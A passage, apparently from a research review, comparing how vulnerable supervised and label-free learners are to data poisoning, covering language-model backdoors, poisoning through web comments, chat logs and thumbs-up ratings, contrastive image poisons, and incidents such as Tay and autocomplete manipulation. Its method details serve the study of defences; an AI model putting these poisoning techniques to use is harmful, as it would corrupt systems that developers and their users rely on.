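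This behaviour also seems to require far more poisoned documents than gibberish does. With the rare string as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, the largest agent produced the command at least once for only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test such small amounts with the more effective trigger.

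### Poison in web comments

An attacker can try to poison training data by posting comments on web pages, without owning a website or editing Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such a comment would end up in training data. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large public web archive. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of an open training pipeline. Together, these rates imply success on about 0.13% of pages, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach that many, but for ethical reasons they did not try it on real sites.

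The filters were not designed to detect poison, and some other common processing would remove more of it. Rewriting the documents with a language model removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that included poison favouring one company over a competitor. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this difference to 2.6 points. In a model with 65 million parameters, it reduced the difference from 18.6 points to 7.4.

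Larger models therefore kept less of the poison's effect in Graf and colleagues' experiments, whereas they were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues'. The two results may be compatible, because Graf and colleagues' poison consisted of questions and answers, a format that also worked poorly in Hu and colleagues' tests, and had no trigger to distinguish it from ordinary conversation. Neither study tested models above 4 billion parameters, so the results don't establish what would happen in the largest current models.

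### Conversations as training data

If a chat service's provider trains on what users type, an attacker can try to poison the model more directly, by sending queries instead of publishing documents. Many providers allow themselves to train on this text. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of privacy policies, found that all six developers it examined train on chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some do not. According to a summary by Stanford (2025), the six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (July 2025) also lists DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI as training on user inputs by default. It lists Anthropic as doing so only if the user opts in or the company flags the conversation for a policy violation, so Anthropic's default apparently changed soon afterwards.

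Business customers often have different terms. OpenAI's policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *AI Model Training Data Use*, allows training on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but by default excludes data that developers send through its API. The API is the obvious way to send thousands of automated queries, so an attacker would probably have to use consumer accounts instead.

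We can't tell from a company's permission to train on chats how it filters them or what it uses them for. If it added whole conversations to its pretraining text, an attacker's messages would be much like poisoned web pages. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, short enough to send as chat messages. But the company might train the model to predict only the assistant's side of each conversation. The attacker's words would then be context instead of targets, so the attacker would have to get the model to write the poison. Filters that remove gibberish, repeated messages or abusive accounts could also stop an attack that works on web text.

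The pretraining experiments don't test whether repeated queries can poison a model, because the researchers put the poison directly into the dataset. The threat is familiar from cases such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. *Optimus* (2025), which proposes a defence against toxic training data, considers attackers who pose as ordinary users of a chatbot that keeps learning from recent conversations. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that submitted prompts alone can poison a safety classifier when its developer retrains it on them, but that classifier learns from labelled data.

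A conversation can also have lasting effects without any training. Some assistants save notes about a user and read them in later conversations, so an attacker who gets a false or malicious note saved can influence later replies. This changes stored text but not the model's weights. Deleting the note removes the problem, and other users are unaffected unless they share the same memory. Hu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that planted backdoors in an agent's long-term memory or in the documents it searches. Such attacks can be serious, but their success does not show whether self-supervised training resists poisoning.

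### Poisoning through ratings

Many chat services let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, which can make more data available for training. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Bryme's *Three settings, three different meanings of "no"*, allow the company to train on the entire conversation if a user rates a reply, even if that user has opted out.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a normal reply and a false one, then gives a thumbs up when the false one appears. The randomness is useful because the attacker can reward the false reply only if the model sometimes produces it, and the reward would change little if the model always produced it.

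The rating is a label. In the main experiments, the model learned by a method called KTO, whose loss for each reply is

1 − σ(f β [r − z])

Here f is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, r measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began, z is a baseline, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the reply more likely when f is 1 and less likely when f is −1. Because the rating determines the direction, the attacker has the same power as the advertiser who clicks "not junk" in their own mail accounts.

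Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback records and used them to train open models with 7 billion parameters. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the main model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before the attack. When the attacker could write the training examples directly, this rose to 97%. With 100 poisoned examples of false financial news mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. The model's general knowledge scores hardly changed.

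The attack was much less reliable when the model had to answer in its own words. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of solutions, but the invented animal and the false news never appeared in its answers with up to 5,000 training examples, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half poisoned, 16% of answers contained the false information. Hillel and colleagues also repeated the invented-animal test with DPO and call the effect comparable, but report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers.

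## Direct comparisons of supervised and unsupervised learners

A few studies trained supervised and unsupervised learners on the same poisoned data, or changed only how a network learned. Nearly all of them used photo datasets and let the attacker edit the training data directly.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Besides the same data, poison rate and kind of attacker, a fair comparison needs the same network for both learners and the same cropping and recolouring of images during training, since a difference in either can look like an effect of labels. Each learner should also face the attack that harms it most. If A(L) is learner L's accuracy after clean training and A(L, p) is its accuracy after training on poison p, then its vulnerability is

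V(L) = the largest value of A(L) − A(L, p) over all poisons p within the attacker's means

Any experiment gives only a lower bound on a learner's vulnerability, because a stronger poison may exist. If one poison lowers a learner's accuracy from 90% to 85% and another lowers it to 40%, its vulnerability is at least 50 points, but a researcher who tried only the first poison would report 5. The bound is probably tighter for supervised learners, because researchers have been attacking them for longer.

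An encoder has no accuracy of its own, because it outputs numbers instead of classes. Researchers therefore put a linear probe on top of it. The probe takes the encoder's output z, gives each class c the score

w_c · z + b_c

and chooses the class with the highest score. The researcher freezes the encoder and uses labelled images to train only the weights w and b. Because the probe is so simple, its accuracy depends mainly on how well the encoder has separated the classes.

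Only a probe trained on clean images isolates the damage that poisoning does to label-free training. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, one that roughly tracks whether an animal is a dog or a cat, and one that responds to the attacker's noise, which differs between dogs and cats. A probe trained on poisoned images may rely on the second number and fail on clean images, while a probe trained on clean images has to use the first number and may work well with the same encoder.

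### Self-supervised training as a defence against backdoors

The strongest evidence in favour of learning without labels comes from a defence. In a common backdoor attack, the attacker puts a trigger on pictures of cats, say, and labels them as dogs. A supervised network can lower its loss by linking the trigger to the label. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, break that link in three stages:

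1. The developer discards all the labels and trains an encoder with SimCLR. The poisoned cats end up near other cats.
2. The developer freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier on all the labelled images. A cat labelled as a dog now has a high loss, so the developer trusts only the half of the images with the lowest losses.
3. The developer discards the labels of the other half and retrains the whole network with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method.

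They also ran the later stages with an encoder trained on labels, which isolates the effect of the first stage. The table gives the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that received the attacker's label. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training images, or 2.5% in the last row.

| Trigger and label | No defence | Later stages, supervised encoder | Stages 1 and 2, self-supervised encoder | All stages, self-supervised encoder |
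|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square, wrong label | 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Faint overlaid picture, wrong label | 98.3 | 99.9 | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| Slight warping, wrong label | 98.6 | 98.4 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Small square, correct label | 99.2 | 98.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 |

Stopping after the second stage reduced accuracy on ordinary images from about 94% to about 82%. The third stage restored it to between 91% and 92%.

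The comparison is well controlled, except that all four attacks were designed for supervised networks. Three of them depend on wrong labels, which the first stage discards. The poisons that plant backdoors in encoders need no wrong labels, and Huang, Li and colleagues did not test them.

Huang, Li and colleagues tried one attack adapted to the defence. The attacker had the whole clean dataset and could cover the entire image with a trigger, designed so that a trained encoder would put all the poisoned images in their own cluster. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without the defence and 1.0% with it. They think the trigger was tuned to one encoder and lost its effect when the developer trained a new one from a different random start. The result is therefore weak evidence that the defence would stop poisons that exploit the training method itself, as the attacks based on random cropping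 do.

### Poison made for labels and poison made for views

*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) comes closest to a matched test for availability attacks. The attacker in this line of research is usually a data owner who wants to publish photographs without letting anyone train a useful model on them. The owner adds faint noise to every image, so the poison rate is normally 100%. In this paper's experiments, the noise changed each pixel by at most 3% of its range.

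Noise aimed at supervised networks usually provides a shortcut. If every dog picture carries the same faint pattern, a supervised network can recognise "dog" by the pattern and never learn what dogs look like. The shortcut is much less useful in contrastive learning, because the encoder has to tell one dog picture from another and both carry the same pattern.

He and colleagues designed Contrastive Poisoning to offer a different shortcut. The attacker looks for noise δ and encoder weights θ that together minimise the contrastive loss on the noisy images:

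minimise L(f_θ; x + δ) over θ and δ, with |δ| at most 8/255 for each pixel

The attacker alternates between training the encoder and adjusting the noise, and backpropagates through the cropping and recolouring so that the noise still works after them. The victim's encoder can then match two views of a poisoned image by their noise, so it represents them almost identically. It may still represent two views of a clean image very differently.

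The noise comes in two versions. In one, each image gets its own noise, and the attacker needs no labels. In the other, all the images in a class get the same noise, so the attacker needs to know the classes. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would score 10%. SimCLR's probe was trained on clean images. Without poison, SimCLR scored 91.8%.

| Poison | Supervised network | SimCLR |
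|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning, made for supervised learning | 8.7% | 81.5% |
| Unlearnable examples, made for supervised learning | 19.9% | 91.3% |
| Contrastive Poisoning, same noise for each class | 10.1% | 60.7% |

The first two rows of the table support the claim that unsupervised learners are much harder to poison, but those poisons were made for supervised learners. The version of Contrastive Poisoning with separate noise for each image reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 44.9%. Even so, all three poisons in the table damaged the supervised network more than any poison in these tests damaged SimCLR.

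The contrastive methods MoCo and BYOL, which use a momentum encoder, held up better than SimCLR against some poisons but worse against others. A momentum encoder is a second copy of the encoder whose weights are a slowly changing average of the first one's, and both methods compare the outputs of the two. Under the most damaging poison for each method, accuracy was 44.9% for SimCLR, 55.1% for MoCo and 56.9% for BYOL. He and colleagues suggest that noise is less effective when it has to make the views match through two different encoders. But the order reversed when all images in a class shared the same noise and the attacker used the same method as the victim. Accuracy was then 68.0% for SimCLR, 61.9% for MoCo and 56.9% for BYOL.

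An attacker who guesses the wrong training method loses most of the effect. When the noise was made for individual images with SimCLR, MoCo still reached 82.0% accuracy and BYOL 85.4%. Developers can also defend fairly well by deleting a quarter of each image's pixels at random and filling them in from the rest, which raised SimCLR's accuracy from 44.9% to 85.6%.

### How little a partial dose does

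Contrastive Poisoning depends heavily on the attacker controlling all of a system's data, and an attacker who sends queries to a shared system will rarely have that control. He et al. compared training on a partly poisoned dataset with training on only its clean part.

| Share of images poisoned | SimCLR trained on everything | SimCLR trained on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
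| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

When 20% of the images were poisoned, they did no more harm than leaving them out would have. He et al. add that earlier poisons for supervised learning lose their effect even faster when some of the data is clean. Results at a 100% poison rate therefore don't show whether an attacker who controls a small share of the data would do more harm to supervised or unsupervised learners.

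### The same poison with a different probe

Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, tested 16 poisons against SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Thirteen were made by methods designed for supervised learning, and ten of these left SimCLR at least 86% accurate, compared with 91.3% on clean data. The other three reduced its accuracy to between 37% and 48%. Two of those three were versions of adversarial poisoning, which had left SimCLR 81.5% accurate in He and colleagues' tests.

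The difference is most likely due to the probe, which Wang and colleagues trained on poisoned images because they assume that someone who collects a poisoned dataset has no clean version of it. That assumption is realistic for a data thief, but training the probe this way lets the poison affect the labelled stage as well as the encoder. The result for Contrastive Poisoning changed much less between the two studies, from 44.9% to 38.7%, as one would expect of noise that damages the encoder itself.

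Wang and colleagues also show that a small change can make a supervised poison work on both learners. They again generated the noise with a supervised network, but this time applied the strong cropping and recolouring used in contrastive training. Unlearnable examples had barely affected SimCLR, but the modified version reduced its accuracy by 38.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 50.3 on CIFAR-100. Much of SimCLR's apparent resistance to this poison therefore came from image alterations that the poison's designers hadn't planned for.

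Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, describe another attack on both supervised and self-supervised learners. It builds on CUDA, an existing method that blurs all the images in a class with the same random filter. Self-supervised learners trained on these images still reached about 70% accuracy, and a stronger blur degraded the images too much to publish. The new attack adds a second filter for each class, fitted to reverse the blur as closely as a filter of its size can. This makes the images look sharper but leaves fine traces that differ between classes, because the restoration is imperfect. Huang, Styborski and colleagues report that the attack did more damage than eight earlier poisons in both kinds of training.

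The attacker must know each image's class to make either of these attacks or the version of Contrastive Poisoning that harms both learners. The resulting noise can still harm a victim that trains without labels.

### Seven poisons on both learners

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2024) give the fullest matched comparison in *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense*. They trained supervised networks and SimCLR on seven poisons and measured accuracy on clean test images. They also trained a supervised network with SimCLR's strong image alterations, which separates the effect of the alterations from that of removing the labels. All figures are percentages.

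| Poison | CIFAR-10, supervised | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | ImageNet-100, supervised | ImageNet-100, supervised with SimCLR's alterations | ImageNet-100, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 90.6 | 77.7 | 75.5 | 71.0 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 12.5 | 75.8 | 8.2 | 16.5 | 41.8 |
| Unlearnable examples | 32.5 | 88.5 | 6.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |
| Robust unlearnable examples | 18.9 | 86.7 | 14.2 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
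| Random pattern for each class | 21.5 | 88.9 | 6.6 | 49.3 | 62.1 |
| One changed pixel for each class | 27.2 | 87.8 | 51.0 | 63.7 | 62.2 |
| CUDA | 21.9 | 66.6 | 6.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 93.6 | 73.1 | 57.5 | 60.4 | 14.8 |

SimCLR did better than ordinary supervised training against all six poisons made for supervised learning. Supervised training did better against Contrastive Poisoning, losing almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 and being nearly four times as accurate as SimCLR on ImageNet-100. The version of Contrastive Poisoning that He and colleagues tested did harm supervised learning, but this one didn't because it gave each image its own noise. SimCLR would have the better average over the seven rows, but mostly because six of the seven poisons targeted supervised learning.

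Comparing the worst result for each learner is fairer. On CIFAR-10, the supervised network lost up to 81 percentage points of accuracy and SimCLR lost up to 24. On ImageNet-100, the gap was smaller, with losses of up to 72 and 56 points. SimCLR's 56 is probably too high. The researchers made three of the ImageNet-100 poisons, including Contrastive Poisoning, for only 26,000 of the 130,000 images, and a network learns less from fewer images even when they are clean. With CUDA, which covered the full set, SimCLR lost 45 points. These results support calling SimCLR "less vulnerable" on both datasets, but "much less" so only on CIFAR-10, the easier one. SimCLR's advantage on CIFAR-10 also shrinks when other poisons are included, since one of Wang and colleagues' 16 poisons reduced its accuracy by 60 points, with the probe trained on poisoned images.

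A large part of SimCLR's advantage comes from the way it alters training images rather than from learning without labels. Across the six poisons made for supervised learning, average accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 15% for ordinary supervised training, 38% for supervised training with SimCLR's alterations, and 51% for SimCLR, so the alterations account for almost two-thirds of the difference. Styborski and colleagues argue that the training objective also matters. Even with strong alterations, the supervised network gave poisoned images of the same class very similar representations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for SimCLR.

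Their own defence, VESPR, brings labels back by training one network on the contrastive and supervised losses together. The supervised part quickly learns to rely on the poison, so noise designed to confuse it tends to hide the poison. VESPR adds this noise to one of the two views, so the contrastive part has to match the views by other features. On ImageNet-100, VESPR raised the worst accuracy across the seven poisons from SimCLR's 14.8% to 45.2% and the average from 46% to 55%. Labels can therefore help defend a network as well as make it vulnerable, even when every image is poisoned.

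### Semi-supervised learners

In semi-supervised learning, an attacker can leave the labelled data alone and poison only the unlabelled part. Carlini attacked methods that train on their own confident predictions. The attacker wants a particular picture x\* to receive a chosen label, and knows one labelled picture x′ that has it. The attacker adds a series of blends between them:

x_α = (1 − α) x′ + α x\*, with α running from 0 to 1

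The network first learns the label of x′. It then assigns the same label to the nearest blend, trains on that prediction, and repeats this with the next one. In one run, the label reached x\* after about 80 passes through the data. The blends work like the bridge points in clustering, except that they carry a label across the gap. The attack succeeded in seven of eight trials with three times as many blends near x′ as near x\*, and in four with evenly spaced blends.

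The attack succeeded in about two-thirds of trials across three methods and three datasets when 0.1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned, and in 91% when 0.5% was poisoned. The 1% figure for a comparable supervised attack comes from an earlier study by other researchers. Carlini did not run that attack on the same network, so the tenfold difference is only a rough guide. Carlini notes that a supervised attacker who could also choose the labels could teach a network the error by mislabelling an example, although a reviewer could easily spot the wrong label.

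An attacker who knew none of the training images did worse, making the network assign the chosen label in about half of trials at a poison rate of 1%. All of these attacks still made the network misclassify the picture.

More accurate methods were easier to poison. The attack rarely worked on four older methods, which reached about 60% accuracy, but succeeded more than 80% of the time on three modern ones. When Carlini weakened the modern methods by using smaller networks and shorter training, the attack became less effective. He suggests that a method that learns more from unlabelled data also learns more from the poison.

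Adding trustworthy labels made the attack less successful against one method but not another. When the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images rose from 40 to 4,000, the attack's success against MixMatch fell from five of eight trials to one of eight. Against FixMatch, a more accurate method, it stayed at seven of eight. Few other experiments vary the number of trustworthy labels while keeping the attack and the poison rate the same, but eight trials are too few to measure the effect precisely.

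Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, studied backdoors in the same kind of learner. They first tried existing attacks, poisoning 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Three attacks designed for supervised learning succeeded on at most about 10% of triggered images, and mostly on fewer than 3%. Strong cropping removed small triggers and other image alterations destroyed delicate noise, so the network often failed to predict the label the attacker needed.

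They then used a faint repeating grid over the whole image as a trigger, designed to withstand this treatment, and put it on pictures that already belonged to the target class. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, the new attack succeeded on more than 80% of triggered images for most combinations of dataset and method. The attacker didn't know the network's design or have any of its training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) similarly reports that two simple attacks work without any control over labels as long as the trigger survives the alterations.

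Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that poisoning is a much more serious problem for semi-supervised than for fully supervised learning, because nobody inspects the unlabelled data. Saha and colleagues likewise expected backdoors to be more effective in self-supervised learning, which is designed to use large amounts of unlabelled data. Part of this argument is about how easily an attacker can get poison into the dataset. Even if each poisoned image does less damage to a learner, the learner could still be at greater risk if an attacker can add many more images to its data.

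None of these attacks transfers directly to purely unsupervised learning. Carlini's attack needs a true label at one end of the path. In the attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the network must predict the target class correctly before it can link that class to the trigger.

### Poisoning what comes after the encoder

Encoders trained without labels usually become part of systems that use labels. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) assume a clean, frozen encoder and poison only the labelled images used to train a linear classifier on top of it. The attacker knows the encoder, the training data and the training procedure.

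The gradient-cancelling attack was adapted from an earlier study, which had used it to estimate poisoning thresholds. With a frozen encoder and poison equal to 3% of the clean data, it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by 29.5 percentage points, but the poisoned images were obvious noise. When they had to resemble real photographs, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. This restriction weakened the attack by 27 points, whereas a similar one had weakened it by only about 10 points when the whole network was learning from labels, so a frozen encoder seems to make inconspicuous poison harder to create.

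The researchers recovered some of the lost effect by calculating which encoder outputs would do the most damage, then altering real photographs until the encoder produced something close to those outputs. Under their strictest setting for visual similarity, the classifier lost 6.3 points when the encoder had trained on CIFAR-10 itself and 21.5 points when the encoder had trained on ImageNet, a different dataset. With the ImageNet encoder, about a tenth of the poisoned images had abnormal pixel values that a filter might catch.

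Lu, Yang and colleagues also tested unlearnable examples on every training image and found that they did much less harm to a classifier on a frozen encoder than to a network trained from scratch. This fits the backdoor defence, where freezing a self-supervised encoder also limited the effect of wrong labels. But any damage in these experiments enters through labelled data, so it shows that a system can be vulnerable even when its label-free encoder is sound. It is not evidence that label-free training itself can go wrong.

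### No comparison under query access alone

No published study appears to compare supervised and unsupervised learners when the attacker can only send queries. In all the comparisons above, the attacker alters or adds to a stored dataset before training, and in the availability tests the attacker usually controls the whole dataset. None of the attackers improves the poison by watching how the victim responds. The experiments on test-time adaptation come closer to query access, but they don't include a supervised learner for comparison.

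A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. A researcher could deploy two copies of one classifier and send both the same stream of images, except for perhaps 5% supplied by an attacker. One copy would update on its images without labels, and the other would update on its images with labels. The attacker would design a separate attack for each copy, using the same number of queries.

The researcher would still have to decide who labels the attacker's images. As with the mail filter, the labelled copy might be easier to poison if users supply the labels and harder if trusted reviewers do, so a useful experiment would test both.

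## Incidents in deployed systems

Members of the public can normally only query a deployed system, so cases where they corrupted one might provide evidence that the controlled comparisons lack. An incident counts as poisoning only if the system learned from what people sent, and it is relevant to unsupervised learning only if that learning used no labels. It is rarely clear from published accounts of the best-known incidents whether either condition was met.

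### What Microsoft said about Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American's speech, on Twitter and two messaging services. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Tay is now the standard example of a system that its users poisoned.

Microsoft's early statements encouraged that reading. The company had promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and explained the next day that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). On launch day, Fortune (2016) described a narrower kind of learning, in which Tay would record its conversations with users to tailor its speech to each of them.

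The later statements were vaguer. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek, for *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In its official apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability its developers had overlooked. It did not name the vulnerability or claim that users' messages had changed the model. It did write that it had expected Tay to improve through more interaction, but this could have meant that engineers would retrain the model later.

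### How much of Tay's output was repetition

Tay's vulnerability was probably its "repeat after me" command, which made it copy the user's next message. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), Davi Ottenheimer reports that he analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that the offensive ones were almost always dictated by users. He adds that attackers shared screenshots of only Tay's reply, which made the copied words look spontaneous. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), based on a search of more than 96,000 tweets, attributes many, but not all, of the nastiest to copying.

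Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the events on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), without access to Tay's code. Users of the message board 4chan spent almost six hours trying to provoke Tay, with little lasting effect. Then someone found the "repeat after me" command by chance, and five minutes later another user posted instructions for it. The timing suggests that the command did more damage than the hours of abuse. Thomas at first wrote that Tay had absorbed the dictated phrases and reused them, but he withdrew the claim when he could find no example.

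Copying of this kind requires no learning. Ingram mentions a Coca-Cola bot that reposted messages from fans. Journalists at Gawker had induced it to post passages from *Mein Kampf* the year before.

The main evidence that Tay did learn is a single exchange. In an ordinary conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats this as proof that Tay had learned the attackers' language. Thomas thought the reply looked like a typical computer-generated sentence, stitched together from a large body of text. Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before launch, and that data could easily have linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism.

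The Verge found other odd remarks that nobody had dictated, including contradictory ones about Caitlyn Jenner. These have the same weakness as evidence. Showing poisoning would require asking a copy of Tay saved at launch the same questions and getting different answers, which only Microsoft could have done. The records of individual conversations that Fortune described should affect only the user they concern, like an assistant's saved notes, so they would not explain the Gervais reply either, unless that user had been abusive earlier.

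Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned from its users, and an account in the AI Incident Database notes that nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the "repeat after me" command was a built-in feature. Later writers have been more confident. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on Tay states that the bot used conversations as training data, that attackers skewed this data with the "repeat after me" command, and that Tay then repeated abuse to innocent users unprompted. The entry cites Microsoft's apology, which contains none of those details; the IEEE Spectrum article with its one example; and two other incident databases.

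Cinà and colleagues also present Tay as a system that learned offensive statements, as does Hershkovitz (2026) in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. Their agreement adds little, because no public evidence has appeared since 2016 that would settle whether Tay learned from its attackers. It may have, but most of what made it notorious can be explained without such learning, and Microsoft never described a learning rule that could be classified as supervised or unsupervised.

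### Chatbots whose makers described the learning

Two smaller cases tell us more about the mechanism because the accounts come from the people who built the systems. NDTV describes *Bot or Not?*, a 2014 game in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a program. The program learned from earlier conversations, and its maker, Anthony Garvan, wrote that it started to go wrong after the game became popular on Reddit.

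Thomas reproduced the other account, a programmer's comment on the forum Hacker News. The programmer's chatbot started making racist remarks a day or two after its launch, and the programmer used the logs to trace them to one especially hostile user. The programmer left the chatbot running to see whether it would recover. Several months later it made such remarks much less often, but it still made them occasionally. This fits the experiments on test-time adaptation, in which benign inputs gradually repaired most of the damage.

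If the account is accurate, one person poisoned a chatbot just by talking to it. A bot that learns phrases from raw conversation probably uses no labels, so this case is closer to the claim than anything known about Tay. But the account is an anonymous anecdote about a hobby project, with no published logs or code.

### Search autocomplete

Autocomplete provides much stronger evidence. When someone starts typing a search, the engine suggests completions based largely on how often and how recently other people have searched for them, so anyone who sends enough fake searches for a phrase can make it look popular. These fake searches are clearly ingested queries, since the attacker only uses the search box.

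Suppose a search engine ranked suggestions only by the previous day's searches, and the most popular completion of a phrase had been searched 40 times. An attacker could make an unknown product the top suggestion by searching for the phrase with the product's name 41 times. Millions of honest searches for other things would not prevent this, because the engine counts each phrase separately. The distributed malware detector had the same weakness with rare pairs of programs.

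For the 2018 study *Game of Missuggestions*, Wang, Mi and colleagues investigated companies that sell manipulation of search suggestions, partly by buying from them. A client chooses the phrase users will type, the suggestion that should appear, and how long it should stay there. The company then generates the searches itself or distributes the work to paid helpers. One Chinese service, iXiala, used a script that site owners added to their web pages. When someone visited such a page, their browser silently sent searches for the promoted phrases. Wang and colleagues found the script on about 10,000 websites. Limiting the number of searches from each address would do little against this method, since the searches come from many ordinary visitors.

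To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues collected 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo. They had no access to the engines' logs, so they looked for signs of manipulation from outside:

1. They compared the meaning of each suggestion with that of the phrase that produced it. For example, "strongvault", the name of an unwanted program, has little to do with "online backup free download". This step reduced the 114 million suggestions to about one million.
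2. They ran searches with and without the suspicious words and compared the results. Somebody can fake thousands of searches for a product much more easily than create thousands of web pages about it, so a supposedly popular phrase with few relevant results is suspicious.

Researchers identified more than 383,000 manipulated suggestions, including at least 0.48% of those collected from Google. A manipulated suggestion typically lasted 34 days, and at least a fifth of the cases promoted things like gambling or malware. The researchers estimate that about 96% of the suggestions their method flagged were manipulated, but they acknowledge that individual cases were difficult to confirm. Their confirmed examples were 150 suggestions that manipulation companies had advertised as their own work and that the researchers then checked by hand.

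This is good evidence that repeated queries can corrupt a deployed system that learns from them. It is more debatable whether the system uses unsupervised learning. The engine estimates what people search for from unlabelled data, which fits the definition, but its core method is counting, which has little in common with clustering or a neural network. The engines also filter suggestions, perhaps with models trained on labelled examples. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* argues that nobody can say exactly how autocomplete works without an audit. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026) also reports that providers keep the details obscure, and it relies on Wang and colleagues for its statement that deliberate searches can manipulate suggestions. Wang and colleagues' measurements date from about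 2017, so the share of manipulated suggestions may now be quite different.

Attackers have also targeted image search, but through false labels. Cinà and colleagues mention extremists who uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels and tagged them as "Jewish baby strollers", so that Google would show the pictures to people searching for that phrase.

### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

Anyone can upload a suspicious file to VirusTotal, which shares uploads with security companies. Some of these companies use the files as training data. According to MITRE's catalogue, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many of the samples had arrived within a short period. They had the same compilation time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had apparently used metame,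 a program that rewrites a file's code, to produce many variants of one real sample.

Most of the variants would not run, but several security companies still began to classify them as members of the ransomware family. MITRE concludes that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise it.

Uploading files to a public service is very close to sending queries, so the incident fits that part of the claim. But the learning was probably supervised, because the harm that MITRE describes depends on companies assigning each file a family name, which a model can then use as a training label. The uploader did not choose these labels but could predict them. A company that grouped the files by code similarity, without names, might also have ended up with a distorted cluster, but MITRE's entry doesn't mention one.

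MITRE's account also doesn't identify any model that retrained on the variants or made more mistakes afterwards. It lists the culprit as unknown, dates the incident only to 2020 and gives no references. The motive is uncertain too. The uploader may have been a criminal testing whether metame could hide ransomware from virus scanners, in which case the files were probing queries for an evasion attack rather than an attempt at poisoning.

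### Recent cases

There seems to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 of outsiders manipulating a deployed system that updates itself on their inputs. Many recent reports of "poisoning" are about something else.

Some incidents involve systems that look up text when they answer a question. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) studies AI agents that search the web and write reports. Moderators of Reddit forums about dietary supplements acknowledged that people were already trying to plant material for such agents to find. In the paper's test, the agents came across planted text for 99 of 460 supplement questions. This could harm someone choosing a supplement, but the agents do not learn from the text they read.

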